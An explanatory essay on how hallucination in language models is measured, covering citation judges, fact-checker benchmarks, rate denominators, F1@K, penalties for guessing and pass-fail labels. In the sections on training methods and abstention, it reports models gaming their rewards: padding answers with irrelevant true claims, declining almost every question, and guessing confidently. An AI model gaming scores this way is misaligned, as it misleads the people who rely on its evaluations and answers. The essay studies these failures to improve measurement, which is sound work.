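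Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checks the complete answer for software packages, imports or functions that do not exist. If it contains even one, the whole answer counts as a hallucination.

To test the judge, two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took about ten hours. The table shows how often the students agreed with each other and how often three automatic judges agreed with the students' final labels.

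| Comparison | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| *HalluHard*'s judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

All the judges were good at checking whether a source exists. HalluHard's judge was the best of the three at checking whether the source supports the claim, which is what we would expect if full text helps. But its lead over SAFE was only seven or eight claims, and the figures are raw agreement, not corrected for chance. In the research domain, 74 to 84 percent of the claims that two leading models made without web search failed the content check. If the ten answers were similar, a judge that rejected every claim without reading anything would have scored about as well as SAFE.

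Here are the hallucination rates, in percent, for the two models the researchers tested both with and without web search. These models were among the strongest available in late 2025.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
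| with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

Web search halved Claude's average hallucination rate, although it did not help Claude with programming or GPT-5.2-thinking with law. On research questions, search reduced the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with a faulty source from 28.1 to 6.4 percent. Subtracting these figures from the overall rates shows that about 47 percent of claims without search, and 46 percent with it, cited a real source that did not support them. So search greatly reduced how often the model invented sources, but barely changed how often it misdescribed real ones. For Claude, the share of claims that misdescribed a real source fell from about 45 to 23 percent.

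The researchers suggest two reasons for this. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. Claude also cited more encyclopedias, while GPT cited more research papers. Encyclopedia entries are easier to read and describe accurately, which may partly explain Claude's lower rate. Someone who needs the original research might still prefer the GPT model's choice of sources, even though it described them less accurately.

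A judge can read a source in full only if it can open it. The researchers left out Gemini with web search because their judge could not open the links Gemini returned. The instructions for legal claims treat a blocked page as a technical failure, not as evidence against the claim. Otherwise, a model that cited subscription journals would appear to hallucinate more than one that cited free websites.

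### True claims with bad citations

Suppose a model correctly writes that workers repainted the Harrow Street Bridge in 1988 but cites a 1989 council report that does not exist. *HalluHard* counts this as a hallucination, although the answer might seem to pass if judged on factual correctness.

But the citation also implies that a certain report exists and contains this information, which is false. Judged by factual correctness, the response therefore also contains a hallucination, provided that the checker lists the citation as a separate claim. The sensible verdict is that the claim about the repainting is true and the citation is hallucinated. A user who only wants the date is not harmed, but a lawyer who cites a non-existent case in a court filing may be in serious trouble even if the legal point is sound.

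HalluHard's combined verdict does not show this difference. Under the instructions for legal claims, a source fails if any detail in the citation is wrong, including the year, the court or the page, and the judge may not correct typing errors. A description of the source fails if the source supports only part of it. A model that accurately described *Brown v. Board of Education* but dated it 1955 instead of 1954 would receive the same label as one that invented a case.

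The separate verdicts do not show how many badly cited claims were true. Under the legal instructions, the judge compares the content only after finding a matching source. Without web search, 84.0 percent of Claude's claims about research were hallucinations and 83.9 percent failed the content check, so nearly every claim with a faulty source seems to have failed on content as well. Finding out whether those claims were true would require another search, for evidence from any source.

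Conversely, a model might write that 5,000 people attended the opening and correctly cite the local history website that got the number wrong. The claim is false, but HalluHard's judge should pass it because the source exists and supports the claim. The benchmark measures whether models describe their sources accurately, which is closer to faithfulness than to factual correctness, except that the model chooses the document.

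The researchers define a hallucination as output supported neither by what the model learned in training nor by the documents it was given. Nobody can easily inspect what a model learned, so they treat a verifiable passage in a real source as evidence that the model is drawing on that source. The lack of such a passage is weaker evidence of hallucination, because a model may have learned a true statement from a textbook and attributed it to the wrong paper. The benchmark counts that statement as hallucinated even though it has a basis in the training data.

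Requiring citations also means that the model has to recall which papers make which points. One of the research questions asks how survival analysis, a branch of statistics, handles incomplete observations. Any textbook on the subject covers this, so a model could explain it correctly without remembering where it learned it. The researchers suspect that attributing points to papers is harder because paper titles appear all over the web, while the details appear mostly in the papers themselves.

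The citation instruction accompanied every question outside programming, so the results do not show how often the models would have made errors without it. *HalluHard* notes that models in the GPT-5 family have reached hallucination rates of around 1 percent without web search on LongFact, which does not require citations. GPT-5-thinking averaged 64.8 percent on HalluHard. The questions, references and rules all differ between the two benchmarks, so the citation requirement cannot explain the whole gap, but a reader who saw only one of these numbers would badly misjudge the model.

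Models also seem less willing to decline when they are writing at length. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked 350 short questions about obscure or invented things, such as the height of the non-existent Mount Everbriar. The models declined to answer these much more often than they declined in the long conversations, and they declined more often when an artwork or paper was invented than when it was real but little known. In the long conversations, models sometimes reused a bad source. About 20 percent of the wrong references in GPT-5.2's first answers reappeared in later ones, so a single wrong reference could count against the model several times.

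A model could also lower its hallucination rate by citing only the few sources it had high confidence in and leaving its riskier statements uncited, even though this would violate the instructions. The program that extracts claims takes only those with both a citation and a description of what the source contains, and the legal version skips expressions of uncertainty. Reporting the share of factual statements that lacked a citation would expose this.

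### Sources that change or disagree

SimpleQA avoids outdated answers by asking about things that should not change. Benchmarks that people might use to choose a chatbot can't always do this, because users want to know about current prices, laws and officeholders. Letting the judge use a search engine keeps the reference up to date, but the same answer can then receive different labels in different months. An evaluator who wants both current evidence and repeatable labels could save a dated copy of each page the judge used.

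Official pages are a good reference for official rules, but they also change. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) generates about 22,000 questions and answers from gov.uk, the British government's website, and uses a version of FActScore to score 11 models on them. If the government changes a benefit rate, the stored answer becomes wrong, and a model that gives the new rate will lose marks. This error is hard to spot because the model's correct answer looks like a hallucination in the results.

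In building SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues mostly removed questions whose sources conflicted, which made the marks more reliable but narrowed what the score covers. Models may well make more mistakes about facts on which sources conflict, since their training data probably contain the same conflicts. Because the benchmark largely omits such facts, its scores may overstate how accurate models are in general.

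Removing questions does not work for long answers, because the claims to check depend on what the model writes. If a newspaper dates a bridge to 1931 and a plaque dates it to 1932, SAFE's language model has to weigh the two sources and label the claimed date "supported" or "not supported". It would be better to write down which source takes priority, as Liu and colleagues recommend, and to keep a separate label for conflicts that the rule does not settle.

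### Professional fact-checkers

Experts can weigh conflicting sources, notice that a page is out of date and call someone who knows. The British charity Full Fact uses its own fact-checkers this way. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, it promises to judge chatbots by the editorial standards it applies to politicians and newspapers.

The results of the first phase are in Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026. The team spent ten weeks putting the same questions to leading models every day. For this phase, it labelled by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. It wrote a benchmark answer to each question and judged the responses on five criteria:

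- Factuality: the claims are verifiably accurate, there is no hallucination, and the answer represents the evidence correctly.
- Transparency: the model cites good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion.
- Timeliness: the information is current, or the model recognises that it may not be.
- Consistency: the model gives materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings.
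- Civic responsibility: the answer is balanced on democratically important questions and does not amplify misinformation.

Full Fact's definition of factuality includes hallucination as one of several faults, so a low factuality mark doesn't necessarily mean that the model made anything up. Most benchmarks would give an outdated figure the same label as an invented one. Full Fact can record the outdated figure under timeliness, which separates errors like the Tokyo answer from errors like the Cape Town one.

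Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive civic topics. But some answers presented old information as current or did not reflect a policy change. Several also stated a single rule where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. To take an example that is not from Full Fact, "patients pay a charge for each prescription" is broadly right about England and wrong about the other three nations. A judge whose reference is a web page about England would find the statement supported, but a fact-checker who knows the subject would notice that it doesn't specify England.

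Fact-checkers are slow and expensive, and 22 questions cannot represent everything people ask. Words such as "balanced" leave room for disagreement, and the labels depend heavily on one organisation's judgement. Full Fact reduces this risk by publishing its questions and benchmark answers so that others can dispute them. Like any other reference, those answers must be kept up to date, because a policy may change during ten weeks of daily questions.

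The choice of questions also affects the rate. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests chatbots on false claims that its analysts have identified. In its 2025 audit, the chatbots answered every prompt and were wrong 35 percent of the time, whereas a year earlier they had sometimes declined to answer. Even if the analysts' verdicts are excellent, 35 percent is the error rate on prompts about known falsehoods, and it is weak evidence of how often the chatbots are wrong about cooking or geography.

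Expert references are most valuable for new rumours, because an automatic judge may find nothing online except the rumour itself. In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims in circulation. The models gave misinformation both before and after the charity published its own articles on the subject. The later errors suggest that an automatic judge that relies on a language model may also fail to find or use a correct source that is already on the web.

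## What a hallucination rate is a rate of

After a checker has labelled the claims in an answer, we can calculate a hallucination rate from the labels in more than one way. Of the six claims about the Harrow Street Bridge, the reference supports two and contradicts one. Evidence from elsewhere confirms the repainting and refutes the crowd figure, but nothing settles the claim about the sketch on the train. These labels can give five different hallucination rates.

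| What counts as a hallucination | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A claim the reference contradicts | All six claims | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| A claim that any evidence shows to be false | All six claims | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| A claim that any evidence shows to be false | Claims the checker could decide | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| A claim that no evidence found supports | All six claims | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| A claim the reference does not support | All six claims | 4 of 6 (67%) |

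The highest rate is four times the lowest, although the answer and the evidence are the same. The three rates in the middle differ only in how the undecided claim about the sketch on the train is counted. Counting it as true gives 33 percent, counting it as false gives 50 percent, and leaving it out gives 40 percent. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that undecided claims are false as often as decided ones. That may understate how often the model is wrong, because a checker is especially likely to find no evidence about invented details.

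It would be better to report both that 33 percent of the claims are false and that 17 percent are undecided. If the checker's other verdicts are right, the true share of false claims is between 33 and 50 percent. Readers can also calculate all three middle rates from these two numbers.

The wider the range, the more the result depends on missing evidence. The range would be less than 3 points wide for the 85,022 claims from multi-agent systems, but 42 points wide for the items annotators labelled in the *VERISCORE* study, so any single rate for those items would be largely a guess.

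### Precision, recall and F1@K

Benchmarks for long answers often report precision, which for a single answer is the same share of supported claims that FActScore uses. If S of an answer's T claims have support:

P = S / T

The bridge answer has a precision (P) of 3/6, or 0.5, if the checker can use all the evidence. The share of unsupported claims is 1 − P.

A model can easily raise its precision without telling the user anything more. If it writes only "The Harrow Street Bridge is a steel arch bridge", its precision is 1. It can also pad its answer with obvious facts, such as that steel contains iron. Adding six of these to the original answer would raise its precision from 3/6 to 9/12, or 0.75, but the answer would still give the wrong opening date.

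F1@K, the LongFact score, discourages very short answers by combining precision with a form of recall. K is the number of supported claims that a good answer should contain:

R = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so an answer needs both to be high to score well. It is zero if the evidence supports none of the answer's claims. With K set to 6, the one-sentence answer scores 0.29 and the original answer scores 0.50. The padded answer scores 0.86, because the safe facts raise its recall as well as its precision. F1@K therefore fixes the problem with short answers but makes the problem with padding worse.

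K is also arbitrary, since nobody knows how many facts an answer about a bridge should contain. The original answer scores 0.67 if K is 3 and 0.33 if K is 12. FactAlign sets K to 100. Other researchers use the median number of claims made by the models in their study, so a model's score can depend on which other models they tested.

### Five training methods, scored several ways

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such choices matter in practice. It studies five published methods for training models to be more factual. Two, FLAME and FactAlign, collect a model's answers, rate how factual they are, and train the model to prefer the better ones. The other three, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH, use reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps writing new answers during training and receives a reward for each.

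The original papers used different models, questions and metrics, so their results were not comparable. Amatya and colleagues first tried to reproduce each result in its original setting, but could not fully reproduce any of them. They then trained the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with each of the five methods and tested all the versions on the same prompts: 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, all 817 from TruthfulQA, 495 requests for biographies, and 253 other requests for factual information (Alpaca-Fact). For the long answers, they used *VERISCORE*'s method to extract the claims and check each against ten web search results.

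No method was substantially better than the untrained model. Two gains on long answers were statistically significant, but one came from a model that wrote almost nothing, and the other was a 0.017 increase in F1@K. This doesn't prove that the methods fail, because Amatya and colleagues trained each version only once, and often for less time than the method's inventors did. FactGRPO, for example, received about a tenth of its original training.

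Changing the scoring had much larger effects than changing the training method.

| Change in scoring | Effect |
|---|---|
| Remove claims irrelevant to the request | Precision falls by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact |
| Check biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web | Precision falls by about 20 points |
| Raise K from 5 to 29 on biographies | The untrained model's F1@K falls from 0.442 to 0.331 |
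| Leave out answers that contain no claims | FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact rises from 10.1% to 78.1% |

The figures in the first two rows are for the models that wrote long answers.

The irrelevant claims in the first row are real cases of padding. One version of the FactGRPO model, asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, replied that it had no information about him. It then explained that garden designers consider the climate and the soil, and named several famous designers. This answer scored 0.93 out of a possible 1 on the factual part of the reward, S / (1 + T). Amatya and colleagues had left the relevance part of the reward out of that training run, but adding it made no measurable difference. For every method that produced long answers, about two-fifths of those answers contained at least one supported but irrelevant claim. The drop in precision is probably somewhat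 overstated, because the language model that filtered the claims was correct on only 55 percent of those it removed.

Checking against Wikipedia reduced the untrained model's precision on biographies from 35.1 to 14.0 percent, so the share of claims counted as unsupported rose from 65 to 86 percent for the same biographies. The ranking of the methods also changed, with FLAME and FactGRPO moving from slightly below the untrained model to above it. The FactAlign paper had found that replacing Google with Wikipedia made very little difference. The results probably differ because FactAlign searched all of Wikipedia, whereas Amatya and colleagues used only the article about the person.

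The values of K in the third row come from medians for different groups of models. K was 5 for a group of twelve that included five versions of FAITH, whose very short answers lowered the median, and 29 for a single model scored alone. Most of the rankings stayed the same despite these changes, but FactGRPO's only statistically significant gain was no longer significant after adding another training run to the group raised K from 20 to 23 on biographies.

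The last row covers answers for which S / T is undefined because T is zero. FAITH learned from short gold answers, and the average length of its biographies fell from 274 words to 3. An extraction program finds no claims in most answers that short. Amatya and colleagues gave answers without claims a precision of zero, which is why FAITH scored 10.1 percent on Alpaca-Fact. The two figures in the table imply that only about 13 percent of its answers contained a claim.

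FAITH's rate of unsupported claims could be 90 percent if answers without claims count as complete failures, 22 percent if they are excluded, or 3 percent if they count as free of hallucinations. The 90 percent figure makes no sense as a hallucination rate, because an answer without claims can't contain a false one. The 3 percent figure would make FAITH look extremely reliable, when it has mostly stopped answering in sentences. Any report of these rates needs to include the share of answers without claims.

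The precision also depends on how the claims are averaged. The untrained model's biographies contained 27.6 claims on average, of which web search supported 12.0, or 43 percent of all claims pooled together. The precision of 35.1 percent is instead an average over biographies, so a biography with three claims counts as much as one with fifty. It is lower because biographies with fewer claims tended to have a smaller share of them supported.

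To test the automatic verdicts, two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims without seeing those verdicts. They agreed that 24 of the 300 were not claims at all. They agreed 78 percent of the time on whether the web evidence supported a claim (κ = 0.50). Where they agreed, the automatic verdict matched theirs 84 percent of the time (κ = 0.65), if claims that the evidence did not settle are counted as unsupported.

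The checker's mistakes were mostly rejections of supported claims. It was right on 97 percent of the claims it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected. If those figures held generally and the checker accepted 40 claims out of 100, it would have wrongly accepted about one and wrongly rejected about 21. The unsupported share would then be 40 percent, not the 60 percent the checker reported. This correction is rough, because the figures cover only claims on which the two researchers agreed, and the remaining claims were probably harder. But it suggests that rates from automatic checkers of this kind are more likely to be too high than too low.

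### Questions the model declines

Short questions avoid most of these problems, since each answer makes one claim that matters. They raise another problem, because a model can decline to answer. SimpleQA's grader therefore marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that gpt-5-thinking had an accuracy of 0.55 and a hallucination rate of 0.40 on SimpleQA without web access. Both figures are shares of all the questions, including those the model declined to answer, although the card describes SimpleQA as measuring "accuracy for attempted answers". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the abstention rates for two other models on the same test, and for each of them the correct, incorrect and declined shares add up to 100 percent. Elsewhere in the card, "hallucination rate" instead means the share of factual claims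 that contain an error.

The table below shows the card's results recalculated with two other denominators. All figures are percentages, and the new ones are approximate because the originals are rounded.

| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of those attempted | Wrong, out of those not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55 | 5 | 40 | 42 | 89 |
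| OpenAI o3 | 54 | 0 | 46 | 46 | 100 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 52 | 26 | 54 | 33 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 24 | 1 | 75 | 76 | 99 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11 | 58 | 31 | 74 | 35 |

The smallest model, gpt-5-thinking-nano, looks fairly good by the first and last of the three rates and very bad by the middle one. It gave a wrong answer to fewer than a third of the questions, mainly because it declined so many. When it answered, it was wrong about three times out of four.

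The three rates have different uses. Dividing wrong answers by all questions shows how often someone asking them would have received a wrong answer. Dividing by attempted questions shows how far to trust an answer the model has given. The last rate shows how often, when the model didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one instead of saying it didn't know.

The middle rate can be very misleading about whether a model has improved. KnowRL reports that its training raised a model's accuracy on the SimpleQA questions it attempted from 1.92 to 4.56 percent. Amatya and colleagues tested the released model on 500 of the questions and found a similar rise, from 2.00 to 5.71 percent. But the share of questions the model declined rose from 10.2 to 93.0 percent, and the number it answered correctly fell from nine to two. Wrong answers fell from 88 to 7 percent of all questions, mainly because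 the model declined so many more, but only from 98 to 94 percent of those it attempted.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses the last of the three denominators. It designed its benchmark to test both whether models can recall facts and whether they abstain when they don't know, as *AA-Omniscience* (2025) explains. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. A language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives the formula:

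hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

By this formula, gpt-5-thinking's 40 percent on SimpleQA would have been 89 percent.

The page also reports a net score, which adds points for correct answers, subtracts them for incorrect ones and ignores abstentions. It runs from −100 to 100, and zero means a model was wrong as often as it was right. The percentage of wrong answers is therefore the accuracy minus the net score. The table combines figures from that page and from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

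| Model | Correct | Net score | Wrong, out of all questions | Published formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 67 | about 12% | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 48 | about 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 54 | about 5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 46 | about 2% | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 gave fewer wrong answers than Claude Opus 5.5 but has the higher hallucination rate. The rate divides wrong answers by the questions a model did not answer correctly, and Fable has fewer of those because it answered more questions correctly. Its rate is above 50 percent even allowing for rounding, which could put it anywhere from 51 to 63 percent.

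A model's hallucination rate can even rise when its only change is to learn something. Suppose that a model answers 50 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 40. Its rate is 10 wrong answers out of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 20 percent. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it had declined, its rate becomes 10 out of 20, or 50 percent, though its behavior on the questions it still can't answer hasn't changed. When Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88 percent on the original version, The Decoder, a technology news site, explained that a high value "indicates overconfidence, not ignorance". That is a correct description of one model, but comparing the overconfidence of two models is harder, because they failed to answer different sets of questions correctly.

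A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, either. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' page, at 8 percent. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The rate also depends on the model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11 percent when set to reason at length, but 4 percent at the medium setting.

The denominator makes little difference to some comparisons. On the original version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's hallucination rate fell from 92 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Astra's accuracy was 63 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Wrong answers therefore fell from about 38 to 19 percent of all questions, so the drop is about half with either denominator.

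Comparisons between benchmarks are much less safe. OpenAI's launch announcement for the same model first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent and then, later that day, 2 percent, as Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of the page. Both figures are far below 51 percent, but that rate came from a different test and may have had a different denominator.

### Whether scores should penalise guessing

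Most benchmarks don't report a hallucination rate, only the share of answers that are right. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and colleagues argue that this is one reason models still make things up. They compare this scoring to a multiple-choice exam in which a blank answer scores nothing and a guess might be right. If a model has no information about somebody's birthday, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while answering "I don't know" always scores nothing. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses therefore scores higher than one that leaves such questions unanswered.

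Their example compares two small models in the SimpleQA table. OpenAI o4-mini would rank higher on accuracy because it was right 24 percent of the time, against 22 percent for gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it was also wrong almost three times as often.

Kalai and colleagues also attribute hallucination to how models first learn, which is by predicting text. Arbitrary facts that appear rarely, such as a pet's birthday, follow no pattern from which a model could work them out. Later training should teach models to abstain on such questions, but developers have little reason to do this if abstaining lowers the models' scores. They argue that adding a few hallucination tests won't help much while hundreds of other benchmarks still reward guessing. They want the main benchmarks to penalise confident errors more than expressions of uncertainty, and to give partial credit for expressing uncertainty where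 appropriate.

The effect of a penalty is simple to calculate. Suppose that a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −k. A model that has a probability p of being right should expect p − k(1 − p) from answering, which is above zero only if:

p > k / (1 + k)

With no penalty for wrong answers, a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50 percent sure, and with a penalty of 3, only if it is more than 75 percent sure. The net score in AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1.

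The size of the penalty is as arbitrary as K and can decide which model wins. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon have similar net scores, 48 and 46. Out of 100 questions, Opus gets about 65 right and 17 wrong, while Argon gets 48 right and 2 wrong and leaves the rest without a full answer. With no penalty, Opus is ahead by 17 points. With a penalty of 3, Opus scores about 13 and Argon about 42. Someone who wants ideas for a pub quiz would reasonably choose Opus, while a pharmacist would choose Argon. Publishing the number of right, wrong and declined answers lets both apply their own penalty.

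A penalty also doesn't suit every task. When it launched the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that models should never make up factual information, but that attempts that might fail can be useful in other tasks, such as writing new software features. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but someone who asks for the date of a court ruling usually can't check the answer as easily. This counts against Kalai and colleagues' proposal to change all the main benchmarks, but not against changing those that test knowledge.

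Training models on such scores also creates a practical problem. KnowRL's reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for an incorrect answer. Answering therefore gives a higher expected reward than declining only if the model has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. A weak model that can't distinguish questions it would answer correctly from those it wouldn't will score best by declining everything. In four of the training runs by Amatya and colleagues, the model ended up doing nearly that, declining 97 to 100 percent of the questions. This didn't happen in a run that used a lower learning rate after preliminary training on examples. FAITH had the opposite problem. Its reward was meant to encourage appropriate refusals, but the model almost never declined, even though the method classed between 17 and 56 percent of the questions in each test set as outside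 the model's knowledge.

These failures involved small models and particular rewards, so they don't refute Kalai and colleagues' argument about incentives. But they show that a model can score well for caution without learning to recognise which questions it can't answer correctly. To detect this, a benchmark has to check whether the questions a model declines are the ones it would have got wrong, which a hallucination rate alone doesn't measure.

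## One yes-or-no label for a long answer

A hallucination rate over claims describes a large set of answers, but people often want a verdict on each answer. A violation label gives that verdict by marking the answer as hallucinated or not. Producing the label requires a rule for combining the verdicts on separate claims, and the choice of rule matters much more for long answers than for short ones.

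### Why people want a single label

To test a rule for how its model should behave, an AI company has to decide whether each answer breaks the rule. OpenAI's graders do this for forbidden content, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with the company's flagship model would violate the harassment policy. A rule against stating falsehoods has the same form, so it is natural to test it the same way.

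A single label is also useful in training, because a model that learns by reinforcement needs a reward for each answer, and pass or fail is the simplest one. While training GPT-5, for example, OpenAI set it tasks that it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting this. A detector that decides whether to show an answer to a user also has to make one decision about the whole answer. Journalists can explain "one answer in 20 contains a serious error" more easily than a percentage of atomic claims.

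Unlike harassment, a false claim becomes more likely as an ordinary answer gets longer, because almost every sentence is another chance to get something wrong. An ordinary answer about bridges, for example, contains no harassment however long it is.

### Four ways to combine the claims

Suppose that a labeller has checked n claims in an answer and found b bad ones. "Bad" can mean false or merely unsupported, depending on the benchmark. At least four rules can turn these verdicts into one label:

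- **Any bad claim:** the answer fails if b is at least 1.
- **Any major error:** the answer fails if at least one of the bad claims is serious.
- **Threshold:** the answer fails if b/n is above a chosen limit.
- **Core answer:** the answer fails if the claim that responds to the user's question is bad.

Two of the six claims about the Harrow Street Bridge, the opening date and the size of the crowd, are false, so the answer fails under the first rule. It also fails with a 25 percent threshold but passes with a 50 percent threshold. Under the core-answer rule, it fails if the user asked when the bridge opened and passes if the user asked who designed it. The verdict under the major-error rule depends on whether giving 1934 instead of 1931 is a major error, which the rule doesn't specify.

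Valjakka and colleagues use the first rule for both their definitions. The SimpleQA Verified grader comes close to applying the core-answer rule, because it ignores additions that don't contradict the gold answer.

### What length does to the label

Suppose that each claim has a probability p of being bad, and that one bad claim makes another neither more nor less likely. A claim is good with probability 1 − p, so all n claims are good with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Under the any-bad-claim rule, the chance that the answer fails is therefore:

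P(violation) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows this chance for three error rates.

| Claims in the answer | 1% of claims bad | 2% bad | 5% bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 10% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 40% |
| 20 | 18% | 33% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 64% | 92% |
| 100 | 63% | 87% | 99% |

An error rate of 1 percent is realistic for a good model with web access. OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows gpt-5-thinking at or below that rate on three sets of prompts that call for long answers. Even at 1 percent, most answers would fail if each contained 100 claims and the errors were independent.

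The label can also rank a model above another whose claims are more accurate. A model that writes 20 claims per answer and gets 2 percent of them wrong will have at least one error in 33 percent of its answers. A model that writes five claims and gets 5 percent wrong will have one in only 23 percent. A user who wants a thorough account should probably choose the first model. Someone who will act on the answer without checking it might reasonably choose the second, since fewer of its answers contain an error.

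With very long answers, the label barely reflects improvement. If a model halves its error rate per claim from 5 to 2.5 percent, its violation rate on answers with 100 claims falls only from 99 to 92 percent.

Using this label as a reward would teach a model to write less. At an error rate of 2 percent per claim, a model can raise its chance of passing from 67 to 90 percent by cutting its answers from 20 claims to five, without becoming more accurate. It can pass every time by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues criticise the opposite incentive, which is to guess.

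A threshold for the share of wrong claims changes the effect of length and can make longer answers less likely to fail. Suppose an answer fails when more than 10 percent of its claims are wrong, and the model gets 5 percent of its claims wrong. An answer with five claims fails if at least one is wrong, which happens 23 percent of the time. An answer with 50 claims fails only if at least six are wrong, which happens about 4 percent of the time. But a threshold also lets a dangerous mistake pass if the answer contains enough true claims.

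OpenAI saw the effect of length when it compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on conversations in which users had reported factual errors. According to the system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *GPT 5.5*, GPT-5.5's claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct, but its answers contained an error only 3 percent less often. OpenAI attributes this difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer. If the first figure means 23 percent fewer errors per claim, and the errors are independent, at most about a quarter more claims per answer would account for the difference.

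OpenAI corrects for length in its health tests. HealthBench awards points for meeting a list of criteria, so longer answers have more chances to score. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), an answer to HealthBench Professional loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. This correction later reduced GPT-6 Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7. A hallucination label would need the opposite correction, because longer answers have more chances to fail. The GPT-5.5 Instant card describes no such correction for its hallucination tests.

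### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge's mistakes add up over a long answer, as they do over a finely split sentence. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 3 percent of true claims and its mistakes are independent. An answer with 40 claims, all true, passes only if the judge accepts every one, and the chance of that is 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30 percent. The judge would therefore reject about 70 percent of such answers.

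Now suppose that one of the 40 claims is false and the judge catches false claims 80 percent of the time. It will fail this answer 94 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the flawless one, so a reader learns rather little from its verdict. In 14 percent of cases, it will miss the false claim but fail the answer anyway because it wrongly objects to a true one, and anyone who checks only the final label will count that as a success.

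To fail no more than 5 percent of 40-claim answers that are entirely true, the judge could wrongly flag only about one true claim in 780. The automatic checker in the study by Amatya and colleagues was far less accurate than this. About a third of its rejections were mistakes.

A second review of the flagged claims would help. If the second reviewer also wrongly flagged 3 percent of true claims, independently of the first, and an answer failed only when both reviewers flagged the same claim, the share of flawless answers that failed would fall from 70 percent to about 4 percent. The gain would be smaller if both reviewers were language models with similar weaknesses. More real errors would also get through, because both reviewers would have to catch them.

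### OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT

The GPT-5 system card from August 2025 has figures for actual models that can be compared with the formula. OpenAI took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had a language model with web access look for major and minor factual errors in the answers. People who checked this grader's claims agreed with it 75 percent of the time. OpenAI reported the share of claims that were wrong and the share of answers with at least one major error.

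The first three columns of figures below come from OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, and the last column applies the length formula to them. For gpt-5-thinking, the average of 7.2 correct claims per answer is 95.5 percent of the total, so an average answer contained about 7.5 claims. The formula then gives 1 − 0.955⁷·⁵, or about 29 percent.

| Model | Correct claims per answer | Claims that were wrong | Answers with a major error | Predicted answers with any error |
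|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 7.2 | 4.5% | 4.8% | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 7.7 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 70% |
| gpt-5-main | 5.9 | 9.6% | 11.6% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 6.8 | 12.9% | 20.6% | 66% |

The predicted figures are three to six times the published ones, partly because the published figures count only major errors. If that were the only reason, about one in seven of gpt-5-thinking's errors would have been major, and a little over one in five of o3's.

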